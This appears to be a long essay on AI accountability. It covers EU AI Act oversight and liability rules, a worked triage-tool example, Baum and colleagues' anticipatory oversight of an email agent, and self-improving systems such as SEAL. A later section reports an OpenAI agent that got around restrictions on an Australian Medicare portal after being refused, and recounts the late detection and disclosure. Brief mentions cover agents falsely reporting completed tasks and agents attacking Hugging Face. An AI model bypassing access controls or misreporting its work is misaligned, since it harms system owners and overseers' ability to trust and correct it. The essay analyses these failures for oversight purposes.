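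Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and ignore, reverse or stop what it does. The design must also help her stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, although the Tempe crash gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual models of oversight assume identifiable points where a person can step in. An agent that takes dozens of small actions an hour may lack such points, unlike a program that ranks patients one at a time.

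Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the developer must state that level in the instructions. If a system continues to learn, its biased outputs can influence the data it learns from next. The developer must eliminate the risk of such feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible.

Article 26 requires operators to follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think using the system is dangerous, they must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend its use.

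Under Article 25, an operator also takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts another system to a high-risk use. A modification is substantial if the developer didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Changes the system makes through learning don't count if the developer planned and assessed them in advance. Regulators also apply this idea to updates of medical software.

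None of these four articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I.

A high-risk system that is already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A fixed system can therefore stay exempt while it becomes less accurate because the world has changed. The exemption may also discourage its developer from making an improvement large enough to bring it under the rules. For a system that keeps learning, it is unclear how much learning would amount to a significant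 change of design.

### Software as a product

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't provide compensation for people who get hurt. The EU's product liability rules do, and the EU has revised the 1985 version in Directive 2024/2853. Under these rules, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries and certain other losses that its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless.

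The old rules left room for dispute about whether software was a product. Under the new directive it is, even when customers only use it online, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. (Free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity is exempt.)

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product's safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias thought such unpredictability made it unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. Product liability doesn't require blame, so the EU's lawmakers didn't have to show that he was wrong about it.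 They only had to decide whether the cost should fall on the victim or on the manufacturer, which chose the design and can spread the cost over its customers.

Freezing a model's weights doesn't release its developer from liability. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The ability to supply updates is enough for control, so a developer can become liable by leaving a system unchanged.

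The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, though member states may exclude this defence. Another defence is to show that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists.

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, which is hard with an opaque system. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, and the AI Act will supply such rules. They must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. A third party's contributing mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes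 the victim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from that party. This makes it harder to use an overseer as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, at least for compensation.

The new rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. Earlier products stay under the old rules. But if continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the preamble treats it as a new product from the moment of the change. An old system that keeps learning might therefore come under the new rules, while one that no longer learns does not.

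The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Negligence claims against a hospital or a doctor therefore still depend on national law.

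### A triage tool whose patients change

Suppose all the new rules are in force and an emergency department uses an AI tool to decide which patients are urgent. Annex III explicitly lists emergency triage, while the National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the later date. A tool that falls under both categories will probably have to comply from December 2027.

The tool correctly flags 95% of urgent patients under 75, but only 80% of older ones, who more often have a heart attack without chest pain. When the hospital buys it, one urgent patient in five is 75 or over, so the tool catches

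0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92

or 92% of urgent cases. Two years later a neighbouring hospital has closed, and three in five urgent patients are 75 or over. Now the tool catches

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.86

or 86%. If the department sees 1,000 urgent patients a year, the number that the tool misses rises from 80 to 140. The fixed version of the tool hasn't changed at all, and would rate the same patient as it did on the first day.

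Another version of the tool updates its weights every month from the hospital's records of who turned out to be urgent. It could learn to recognise heart attacks in older people, but only if the records are right. Out of 100 urgent older patients, it flags 80. Staff later recognise 12 of the 20 it missed, and the other 8 go home without a diagnosis. The records then contain 92 urgent patients, so the tool appears to catch 87% (80/92) rather than 80%. It also learns from the 8 undiagnosed patients as examples of people who could safely wait, and may become more likely to miss patients like them. Article 15 addresses this kind of feedback loop. One remedy would be for doctors to assess a random sample of patients without seeing the tool's rating.

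| | Fixed version | Version that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Says which patients it tested the tool on, collects results from hospitals, and supplies an update if the tool becomes unsafe | Also answers for how the tool learns, including what counts as an urgent case and when learning should stop |
| Hospital | Checks the tool's accuracy as its patients change, reports problems, and stops using the tool if necessary | Also answers for the quality of the records it supplies |
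| Supervising clinician | Judges the patients she sees and reports errors she notices | The same, but her past experience with the tool is a weaker guide, so she needs to hear about changes |

Suppose an 80-year-old man arrives sweating and nauseous, the tool rates him as able to wait, and he dies of a heart attack in the waiting room. If this was the fixed version, his family could claim that it was defective because it needed an update to stay safe. The developer might reply that it described its test patients in the instructions and told hospitals to recheck the tool if their own patients changed. That reply is reasonable if the developer also collected results from hospitals, as the AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale require. If it never asked for results, it has little basis for objecting that nobody reported a problem. The family could also sue the hospital for negligence, since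 the hospital knew that its patients had become older and could have counted the tool's misses by age.

If the tool was the version that keeps learning, the developer couldn't excuse itself by blaming the hospital's records, because it had decided to let the tool learn from them. The hospital would share responsibility if its staff had kept the records carelessly. If the hospital had retrained the tool without the developer's permission, that would probably count as a substantial modification and make the hospital itself liable as a manufacturer.

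A supervising clinician could hardly have noticed the decline in either version. If twenty clinicians share the work equally, each one sees about four misses in the first year and seven in the third, an increase that could easily be chance. She is to blame if she examined the man, recognised the signs and still followed the tool's rating. If she never saw him because the tool had placed thirty people ahead of him, the people who set up the queue bear more of the blame.

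Even if nobody was negligent, somebody owes the man's family an explanation. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, meaning that someone who could have taken precautions earlier must answer for the outcome regardless of fault. Article 86 of the AI Act is a limited legal counterpart. It will let people ask an operator what part a system listed in Annex III played in a decision that seriously affected them.

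### Whether an AI system could be liable

None of these rules makes the triage tool itself liable. Lawmakers could change that, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, answers three objections to holding AI systems legally responsible but does not argue that we should.

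Waltermann argues that the law can treat almost anything as an agent, because people make the law. This is a reply to the objection that the law can't hold AI systems responsible because they aren't real agents. Medieval courts tried animals, and legal systems have recognised ships and rivers as persons. Conversely, a married woman in the Netherlands couldn't perform legal acts without her husband's consent until 1957, though she was obviously capable of acting.

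A critic could accept this and still think that the law should recognise only real agents. Waltermann doubts that there are any, because people often misjudge the causes of their own actions. In one experiment, magnetic stimulation of the brain caused participants to move a finger, but they reported having chosen which one to move. Such findings weaken the intuition that people have a special kind of agency that machines can't have, but they don't show that the differences between people and machines are irrelevant to law. People who are wrong about why they moved a finger can still learn that drunk drivers go to prison, and avoid driving drunk as a result.

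The remaining objection is that companies would try to escape liability by blaming their machines, as Air Canada did. Waltermann points out that the law can hold several parties liable for the same damage and let the victim collect the full amount from any of them. If the tool, its developer and the hospital were all liable for 100,000 euros, the man's family could get all of it from the developer. The law can therefore hold the tool liable without letting the companies escape, but the family would gain nothing from having the tool as an extra defendant.

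Waltermann describes a gap in German law that needs filling. As she presents the law, if a program breaks a contract but its operator proves that it met its own obligations, the other party is left with the loss. Legislators could make the program liable, but making the operator liable for what its program does would be simpler.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) gives a reason to prefer the simpler solution. Schmitz and Bryson argue that anyone who takes part in a system of legal responsibility must respond to penalties. People do so partly because they can suffer. Companies can't suffer, but they can lose money, and their employees can change how they work. A fine against the fixed triage tool wouldn't affect how it rated the next patient. The version that keeps learning could respond only if its developer turned the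 fine into something it learned from. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears between people and machines an "ethics sink", and blame these arrangements on how people design institutions and technology. They want public bodies to keep clear lines of human accountability and to let staff check that an AI system is working correctly. In the triage case, staff would need regular figures on missed patients.

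Waltermann could reply that deterrence isn't the only purpose of liability. A system with its own insurance, as in List's proposal, could compensate victims even if liability didn't change how it behaved. This might help if several companies had built the tool and the family couldn't find out whose part had failed. But the developer or the hospital would have to pay the premiums, so the tool's liability would in effect be theirs. Maritime law lets people sue a ship because they can have it seized and sold, but a triage tool that had just missed a heart attack would not sell for much.

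## An agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, and how to oversee it

The AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify how one person could oversee an agent that takes dozens of small steps an hour. Baum and colleagues propose a way and develop it through an imaginary case, the Secretary Agent. In it, the leader of a research group lets an AI agent run her professional correspondence. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, turns down unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. She writes to collaborators, students, journalists and administrative staff, and some of what they discuss is confidential.

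### Why watching the agent isn't enough

The researcher could approve every action before the agent takes it. But if the agent handles 40 messages an hour and she needs a minute and a half to check each one, checking takes the whole hour, and she might as well write the replies herself. She could skim instead, but then, like the driver in Tempe, she would only nominally be supervising a machine that is nearly always right.

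The researcher could also leave the agent alone and review its work every Friday. Baum and colleagues describe two kinds of harm that a weekly review would catch too late. In the first, the agent declines each meeting for a reasonable cause, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. But students tend to ask at short notice, so they receive most of the refusals, even though the researcher considers mentoring one of her main duties. In the second, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has asked for it, then does the same for several others, until the confidential work has spread widely. She could still apologise to the students after Friday's review, but it would be too late to retrieve the manuscript.

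A weekly review may not reveal the pattern. Suppose the agent received 100 requests for meetings and declined 30, which seems reasonable for a busy person. If 24 of the requests came from students and the agent declined 18 of those, it turned away 75% of students and only 16% of everyone else. The researcher would see this only if she counted students separately, which she would do only if she already had them in mind. She therefore needs to know what to look for before the agent starts.

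### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues call their approach anticipatory oversight, because the person in charge exerts most of her influence before the agent acts. The idea has older roots in the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided supervising a machine into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. As machines do more by themselves, monitoring gets harder, and more of the supervision has to happen before and after they act. Good managers similarly set goals and limits for people and then judge the results.

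A human secretary, though, picks up a great deal that nobody writes down. The researcher can ask him whether he sees why a request matters, and correct him if he doesn't. An AI agent hasn't spent years around universities, and a conversation with it may leave its underlying tendencies unchanged. So she has to put much more in writing. The resulting document, which Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, has four kinds of content. For the researcher it might include these:

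- Purposes: keep her mornings free for writing, but not at the expense of her students.
- Limits on what the agent may do: it may propose meeting times, but it may not send unpublished work outside the group.
- Considerations for cases that the rules don't settle: she has a duty to mentor, and the group depends on its collaborators' trust.
- Conditions for escalation: stop and ask her before refusing the same student twice in a month.

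The researcher can't monitor every message, but the conditions for escalation let her monitor the kinds she has decided in advance are worth her time. Baum and colleagues therefore see anticipatory oversight as an addition to ordinary monitoring rather than a replacement.

The agenda is their way of achieving what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, in which a system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons. Some of those reasons are close to the action and others are remote. A self-driving car can respond to every reason to brake or give way and still ignore its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the agent responds to a near reason when it declines a meeting because the hour is taken, but it may miss the remoter reason that the researcher is responsible for this student's education. She can test for this by adding that a student has a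 thesis due in May. If the agent still refuses him as before, it isn't tracking her reasons.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp raised a difficulty for this approach. He thinks a system should track reasons that really count, not just whatever moves its user. But some of these reasons may count for everyone, and if the agent tracks one of those, we still don't know whose reason it is or who should answer for the result. Baum and colleagues reply that the researcher's reasons reach the agenda through her roles. Anyone may have some reason to help a struggling student, but she has a particular one because she supervises him. This reply is convincing for a supervisor, but Baum and colleagues accept that it limits the account to people with a recognisable role.

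Her roles also supply much of the agenda before she writes anything, since her university already has a policy on confidentiality. But her roles can conflict, for instance when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. She also can't turn everything into fixed rules. She may want the agent to decline requests from journalists, but not one from an old collaborator who now writes for a newspaper. She couldn't have listed every such exception in advance, so an agenda is better understood as a set of reasons that normally hold but that other reasons can override.

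The agent may not follow the agenda even when it is written down. The developer can train the model to respond to such instructions, build limits into how the agent makes decisions, or put barriers around it, such as a monitor that halts it. A barrier is the simplest solution for the manuscripts, because blocking the agent's access to the folder helps protect them even if the agent doesn't understand confidentiality.

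### The researcher as the one who learns

Anticipatory oversight runs in rounds with three phases. In the specification phase, the researcher writes the agenda, perhaps trying out a draft on simulated messages. In the action phase, the agent works within it. In the inspection phase, she compares the record of the agent's actions with the agenda, hears from people the agent affected, and revises the agenda for the next round. Some rounds take a day and others a term. Baum and colleagues call the process a spiral because each round should improve the agenda.

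By inspecting the agent's work, the researcher can discover commitments she left out of her agenda. She may have thought it too obvious to write that students come first, and notice the omission only when she reads a list of students the agent refused. She may also find cases that the agenda didn't cover, where the agent had to choose what to do. And a collaborator may complain about something she had thought unimportant.

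The researcher is the one who learns here. When she sees the refusals and decides that "fills a gap in the diary" is a poor standard for judging a request, she revises a standard, which is higher-order learning. If the model's weights are fixed, the agent behaves differently the following week only because its context or permissions have changed.

A fixed system suits this method in some ways. Baum and colleagues require that a revision take effect quickly, without a full round of retraining, and a change to written instructions can do that. The model she inspected on Friday is also the one that runs on Monday, so her findings still apply. But she has to find the faults herself. If training left the model with a general preference for well-known correspondents, a rule about meetings with students won't remove it, and the agent may start answering students' emails last instead.

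It would help if the agent could recognise an important message that no rule covers. Baum and colleagues cite experiments by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on tidy ethical problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from a mass of irrelevant detail. The agent may have the same difficulty, since most of the detail in an inbox is irrelevant.

The method also requires software that can hold reasons with exceptions, not only a flat list of rules. The software must keep a record that a person can read, because a million machine-written explanations would be useless to her, and her revisions must reliably reach the agent. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet these requirements. They cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which researchers attacked working agents and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had completed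 a task when they hadn't, which would make an inspection based on their reports unreliable.

They conclude that if high-risk agents can't be overseen effectively without this method, and the software can't yet support it, people should wait before using them. That is strict, but it seems right for agents that could do serious harm. The researcher has an easier option for her inbox. She can let the agent draft replies for a few months before she lets it send any.

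### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the researcher has done all of this well, and a confidential draft still leaks through a kind of exchange that nobody had foreseen. She wasn't careless and couldn't have stopped that particular message, so it might seem that nobody is responsible. Baum and colleagues argue that she still has to answer for it:

1. A role brings a duty to guard against certain harms, as a surgeon must guard against harm during an operation.
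2. The agenda sets out what the researcher's roles require her to protect.
3. When an agent does the work, guarding against those harms consists in writing, checking and revising the agenda.
4. Overseeing the agent is therefore how she fulfils her duty, and after a harm of that kind, the people affected can ask her how she fulfilled it.

The last step relies on the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what we must answer for afterwards depends on what we had a duty to prevent. The collaborator whose draft leaked has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent sent it. The researcher may show that the agenda was adequate and nothing improper happened, or admit that it had a gap but explain why she couldn't have known. She may also deny that the agent caused the leak or that preventing it was her job. If none of these answers is true, she can apologise. She can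 be blamed only if she has no good justification or excuse.

Another philosopher, David Shoemaker, denies that people are answerable for harms they couldn't have foreseen. He says people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened, and the researcher had none when the message went out. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that she had an earlier opportunity when she decided what precautions to take, because taking a precaution against leaks is a response to the reasons against leaking.

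This reply is persuasive if answering only means explaining. The researcher chose to hand over her correspondence, and an explanation is a modest thing to ask of her. If answering also meant paying a fine, the earlier opportunity would be a weaker reason to hold her answerable, because she had used it well. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question.

Often something has gone wrong that a person could have prevented. Baum and colleagues distinguish four such failures, and the examples here apply them to the inbox:

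| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The researcher leaves out her students | The researcher |
| Translation | The software doesn't give the agent the agenda in a usable form | The settings turn a priority with exceptions into a fixed ranking | The developer |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't act on the agenda | It forwards a manuscript despite a clear ban | The developer |
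| Inspection | Nobody compares the record with the agenda | The researcher skips her review, or the log is unreadable | The researcher if she skipped it, the developer if the log is unreadable |

More than one person may have to answer for the same leak. Even when the software was at fault, the researcher owes her collaborator an explanation, and so does the developer.

### The appearance of control, and luck

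A written agenda and inspection reports can make it look as though somebody is in control when nobody is. A university could require every group leader to complete both, and most might copy last year's. Baum and colleagues concede that their method doesn't prevent this, but they argue that it makes the pretence easier to detect, since a real agenda contains reasons and a real inspection looks at patterns over time. The researcher also stays answerable whether or not she has done the paperwork. An outsider could check for pretence by asking what she changed after the last inspection. If she has changed nothing for a year, either the agent is working exceptionally well or she isn't really inspecting it.

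Philosophers call it moral luck when our judgment of someone depends on things outside her control. Two researchers might write the same agenda, but only one might receive a message that exposes a gap in it. It seems unfair that only she should have to answer for it. Baum and colleagues reply that her answerability doesn't depend on how the cases turn out, and that an honest gap can excuse her from blame. They admit that luck still affects whether her agenda anticipates the cases that come up, but they say that accepting some luck is part of having a role at all.

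Their reply addresses blame better than it addresses the burden of answering, since nobody will ask the luckier researcher to explain. Regular inspection reduces this unfairness somewhat, because it can expose the gap in both agendas before either does harm.

Oversight of this kind also takes time, which universities would have to give their researchers. The people affected need a way to complain as well. A student who doesn't know that an agent turned him down is unlikely to ask why.

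### What other theories would make of the same oversight

The researcher could use much the same oversight agenda whichever theory of agency she accepted, but the theory would change her reasons for using it and the faults she looked for.

Schmitz and Bryson regard an AI system in a public office as part of the office's machinery, like its files and procedures, with no moral status. They want humans to remain accountable and offices to check that the system works, and they want AI introduced only where it harms neither an office's legitimacy nor its long-term stability. They worry that an office could lose the variety of moral outlooks that lets officials correct one another. Their recommendations are for public administration, but applied to the inbox they suggest quality control. The researcher would run the agent on old messages with known good answers, measure its errors for each group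 of senders, and treat the refusals to students as a defect. If every group leader at her university used the same agent, it might neglect all their students in the same way, so the university should compare results across groups.

Dung's and Butlin's theories allow the agent to have goals, and if it does, it looks more like a delegate. Baum and colleagues come close to this view. They borrow from economic theories of delegation but reject the assumption that the agent has its own interests. They worry instead that its tendencies may differ from the agenda or drift away from it. The implications for the researcher are inferred from the theories of agency. If training rewarded the model for clearing tasks quickly, the agent may aim to empty the inbox, and a new rule against refusing students might lead it to offer them five minutes each. She should therefore ask the developer what training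 rewarded, and test the agent on cases where clearing the inbox conflicts with helping a student.

On the enactive view of Barandiaran and Almendros, the agent isn't an autonomous agent, because it doesn't sustain itself and has nothing at stake. One can infer that oversight should then attend to the practice the researcher and the agent share, including how it affects her. After a year of not reading her students' messages, she may no longer know which of them are struggling. This is a serious problem for anticipatory oversight on any theory, because the method relies on her judgement, which she acquired by doing the work she has now handed over. She could answer every tenth message herself to keep in touch.

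If the agent were a moral agent, able to act for moral reasons, restraining it with the limits in the agenda would need a justification. This too is an inference. Employers restrain human secretaries, but the secretaries have agreed to the job and can object or resign. The researcher might owe the agent at least a way to object, for instance when she asks it to send a misleading reply. She could justify many of the limits by pointing to the interests of her students and collaborators, and to how little anyone knows about the agent's judgement. It is less clear that the agent would have a complaint on its own behalf, because a being that feels nothing might be able to act morally without being owed moral concern.

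Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, considers AI systems that meet every standard condition of moral agency but have no conscious experience. Semler argues that it sometimes matters whether such a system or a human makes a moral decision, and that there are grounds for reserving certain decisions for humans. Such a system would differ from us in moral status and would lack feeling, and these differences matter for relationships and responsibility.

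The researcher's inbox contains plausible examples, though they aren't Semler's. If she decides to stop supervising a student, he can reasonably want the decision to come from someone who knows him, who may find it painful, and whom he can resent. Who books the seminar room doesn't matter in this way. The agenda could therefore reserve some decisions for the researcher, however accurate the agent became. She would have to make them herself, though, because approving a letter without reading it would wrong the student in much the same way.

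### The agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered part of an Australian government website without permission. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got around the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files.

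The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". What came afterwards took much longer than the intrusion:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
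|---|---|
| 19 June, Australian time | The agent enters the portal (some reports give 18 June) |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the intrusion, and has recorded it internally by the next day |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Government staff begin to deal with the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public |
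| October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary committee |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of an urgent review |

The date of discovery comes from Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

Public reports don't settle whether the agent's weights were fixed. Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns* calls it a model in training, while BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* refers to both a training exercise and an evaluation. Developers normally keep weights fixed throughout an evaluation, and in reinforcement learning they usually keep them fixed during each attempt and update them afterwards. So the weights were probably fixed while the agent was on the portal, but its success there may have influenced a later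 version. If OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers regardless of how the agent got them, an update could have made such intrusions more likely. None of these reports claims this happened.

The four kinds of failure fit the case unevenly. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person in charge, so applying it to a company extends it. OpenAI was also both developer and operator, and was accountable for all four kinds of failure.

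Inspection failed, since the intrusion went unnoticed for 53 days. OpenAI found it only in a review it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to Information Age, that review covered billions of runs, too many for people to read. But software can search records for signs of trouble, such as a refusal followed by access to the same site. OpenAI's ordinary checks either didn't look for this pattern or missed it.

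There is some evidence that OpenAI did not adequately specify the agent's limits. Whether it had set a limit in advance matters more than its statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". An agent should clearly stop and ask when a government website blocks it. According to Infobae, Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Unexpected internet use is thus a condition for escalation, and OpenAI's decision to add the alarm suggests that the June agent had no adequate equivalent.

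OpenAI hasn't published the agent's instructions, so we can't tell whether there was also a failure of translation or compliance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". If it had a usable instruction to respect refusals, it failed to comply. If the instruction existed but never reached it in a form it could apply, the failure was one of translation. If there was no such instruction, the failure was one of specification. The agent would have behaved the same way in all three cases, so investigators would need its instructions as well as its log.

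The later delay doesn't fit any of the four. OpenAI knew about the intrusion by 12 August but told nobody in the Australian government until 10 September. It knew enough to revise its own safeguards, but the website's owners couldn't ask for an explanation of something they hadn't noticed. In Baum and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of answerability. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes Albanese on the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. After OpenAI's email arrived, the government took nine days to inform his office.

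OpenAI eventually gave the kind of answer that Baum and colleagues describe for someone without a good excuse. It apologised in late September and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In October Kwon told the committee that the intrusion shouldn't have happened and that the company's response hadn't been good enough. He said OpenAI would support compulsory disclosure, and that its new monitoring had enabled it to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. That would be a great improvement on the 83 days between the Medicare intrusion and the first email, although the 48-hour figure comes from the company.

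The November recommendations would turn some of this into law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. Companies would have to report incidents within a set time, and those that reported promptly could expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is sensible, since a company that fears punishment has a reason to keep quiet about what its inspections find.

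HeadTopics also states that the agent broke no current law, but Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report, says this is unclear. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is now considering an offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. As in Kiener's argument, a company would have to answer afterwards for the precautions it could have taken, but it would face punishment as well as a duty to explain. The offence would be much easier to justify if a company could defend itself by showing that its precautions were reasonable.

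## Systems that revise their own learning

In most of the cases so far, a person had to find the fault and change the system. Researchers have also built experimental systems that do part of this work themselves. These systems show which parts of learning a machine can take over and which parts people still control.

### How SEAL learns from a passage

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe SEAL, a system that writes its own training material. They compare it to a student who rewrites her lecture notes before an exam because she learns more from her own version.

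In the main experiment, the model receives a short passage and an instruction to list what follows from it. If the passage says that a town's first bridge opened in 1894, the list might include "In 1890 there was no bridge in the town." Zweiger and colleagues call this list a self-edit. Software then trains the model on the passage and the list. Finally, the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

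The training uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves a large grid of weights *W* alone and adds a correction made from two much thinner grids:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With the width of 32 that worked best for SEAL, *B* and *A* together contain 2 × 4,000 × 32 = 256,000. Only these change, so each update is cheap. (The formula leaves out a scaling factor.)

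So far the model has only learned facts. SEAL also learns to write better self-edits, through reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The software trains a temporary copy of the model on each self-edit and tests the copy on the questions. It does this three times per self-edit, because training involves chance. It then picks the self-edit that worked best for each passage and trains the original model to write more like those 50. A round takes 750 trial updates and about six hours on two powerful processors. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds, with these results:

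| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own list, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

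Training on the passage alone barely helped. SEAL's self-edits helped a good deal, although the model still got more than half the questions wrong. But when the researchers changed the instruction to ask for "a long list" instead of "a list", the model scored 49.3% without any reinforcement learning. This one-word change by a person raised the score more than two rounds of self-improvement had with the original wording, although reinforcement learning raised the score further with the new wording too.

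SEAL also forgets. Its scores on earlier passages gradually fell as it learned new ones. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each self-edit and rejects or scales down those that would damage earlier knowledge too much.

### What SEAL leaves to its designers

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles. It could decide whether to add rotated or resized copies of the examples, how fast to learn and how long to continue. After reinforcement learning, it solved the puzzle in 29 of 40 attempts, up from 8 of 40 before. With settings that people had worked out, it solved every puzzle. The researchers had written the list of options and selected eight test puzzles that they knew the model could solve with suitable training. The result shows that a model can learn to choose well from options people provide, which is easier than devising the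 options itself.

| Part of learning | Who decides it in SEAL |
|---|---|
| How to put new facts into training material | The model, within the form that the instruction sets |
| How to train on that material | The model for the puzzles, from a menu; the designers for the passages |
| What to study, and when | The designers |
| What counts as success | The designers, who supply the questions and correct answers |

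SEAL does some higher-order learning, because it improves a method it uses to learn. But it can't revise its standard of success. If the engineering firm's assistant learned in SEAL's way, it could permanently absorb the new fire-safety standard, but it would still favour whatever its training text repeated most often.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a later version of the model could write its own test questions. That would give it some control over the standard it is judged by, but it could then score well by writing easy questions. Someone else would still have to check that high scores meant it had learned the material.

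### A controller inside the system

SEAL's designers decide what it studies and when. Dupoux and colleagues object that people do AI systems' learning for them, and propose a controller called System M that would make these decisions. It would use signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to switch between learning by watching, learning by acting, and replaying memories. A robot that kept dropping cups, for example, might stop practising and watch a person pick one up.

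Dupoux and colleagues would fix System M's rules for a robot's whole life. To find good rules, designers would simulate many lives and keep the starting settings that scored best on a fitness measure they would also write. This might take millions of simulated lives, since each life yields only one result. The proposal is a blueprint, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

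Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that self-improving agents need more than a fixed controller. They define metacognitive learning as a process in which an agent or its designers assess what the agent can do, plan what and how it should learn next, and adjust the plan based on the results. They call it extrinsic when a procedure imposed by people does this, and intrinsic when the agent does it. They prefer the intrinsic kind because a procedure that works in one subject may fail in another, and one that suits a beginner may hold back an expert. They cite research in which models became better at producing answers than at checking them, which made a fixed loop of self-training less effective.

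One of Liu and van der Schaar's examples is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It keeps track of its skills and chooses its next task based on them, and it did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum. But it always acquires new skills in the same way. Liu and van der Schaar compare it with two other agents that do quite different jobs, and acknowledge that their hypothesis needs systematic tests.

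They also say control counts as intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions that shape its learning, even if people programmed it to do so. System M is intrinsic by that test because it is part of the robot, yet it is as rigid as the procedures they criticise. Their arguments about new subjects and growing ability support making the controller revisable, but putting it inside the robot doesn't make it revisable.

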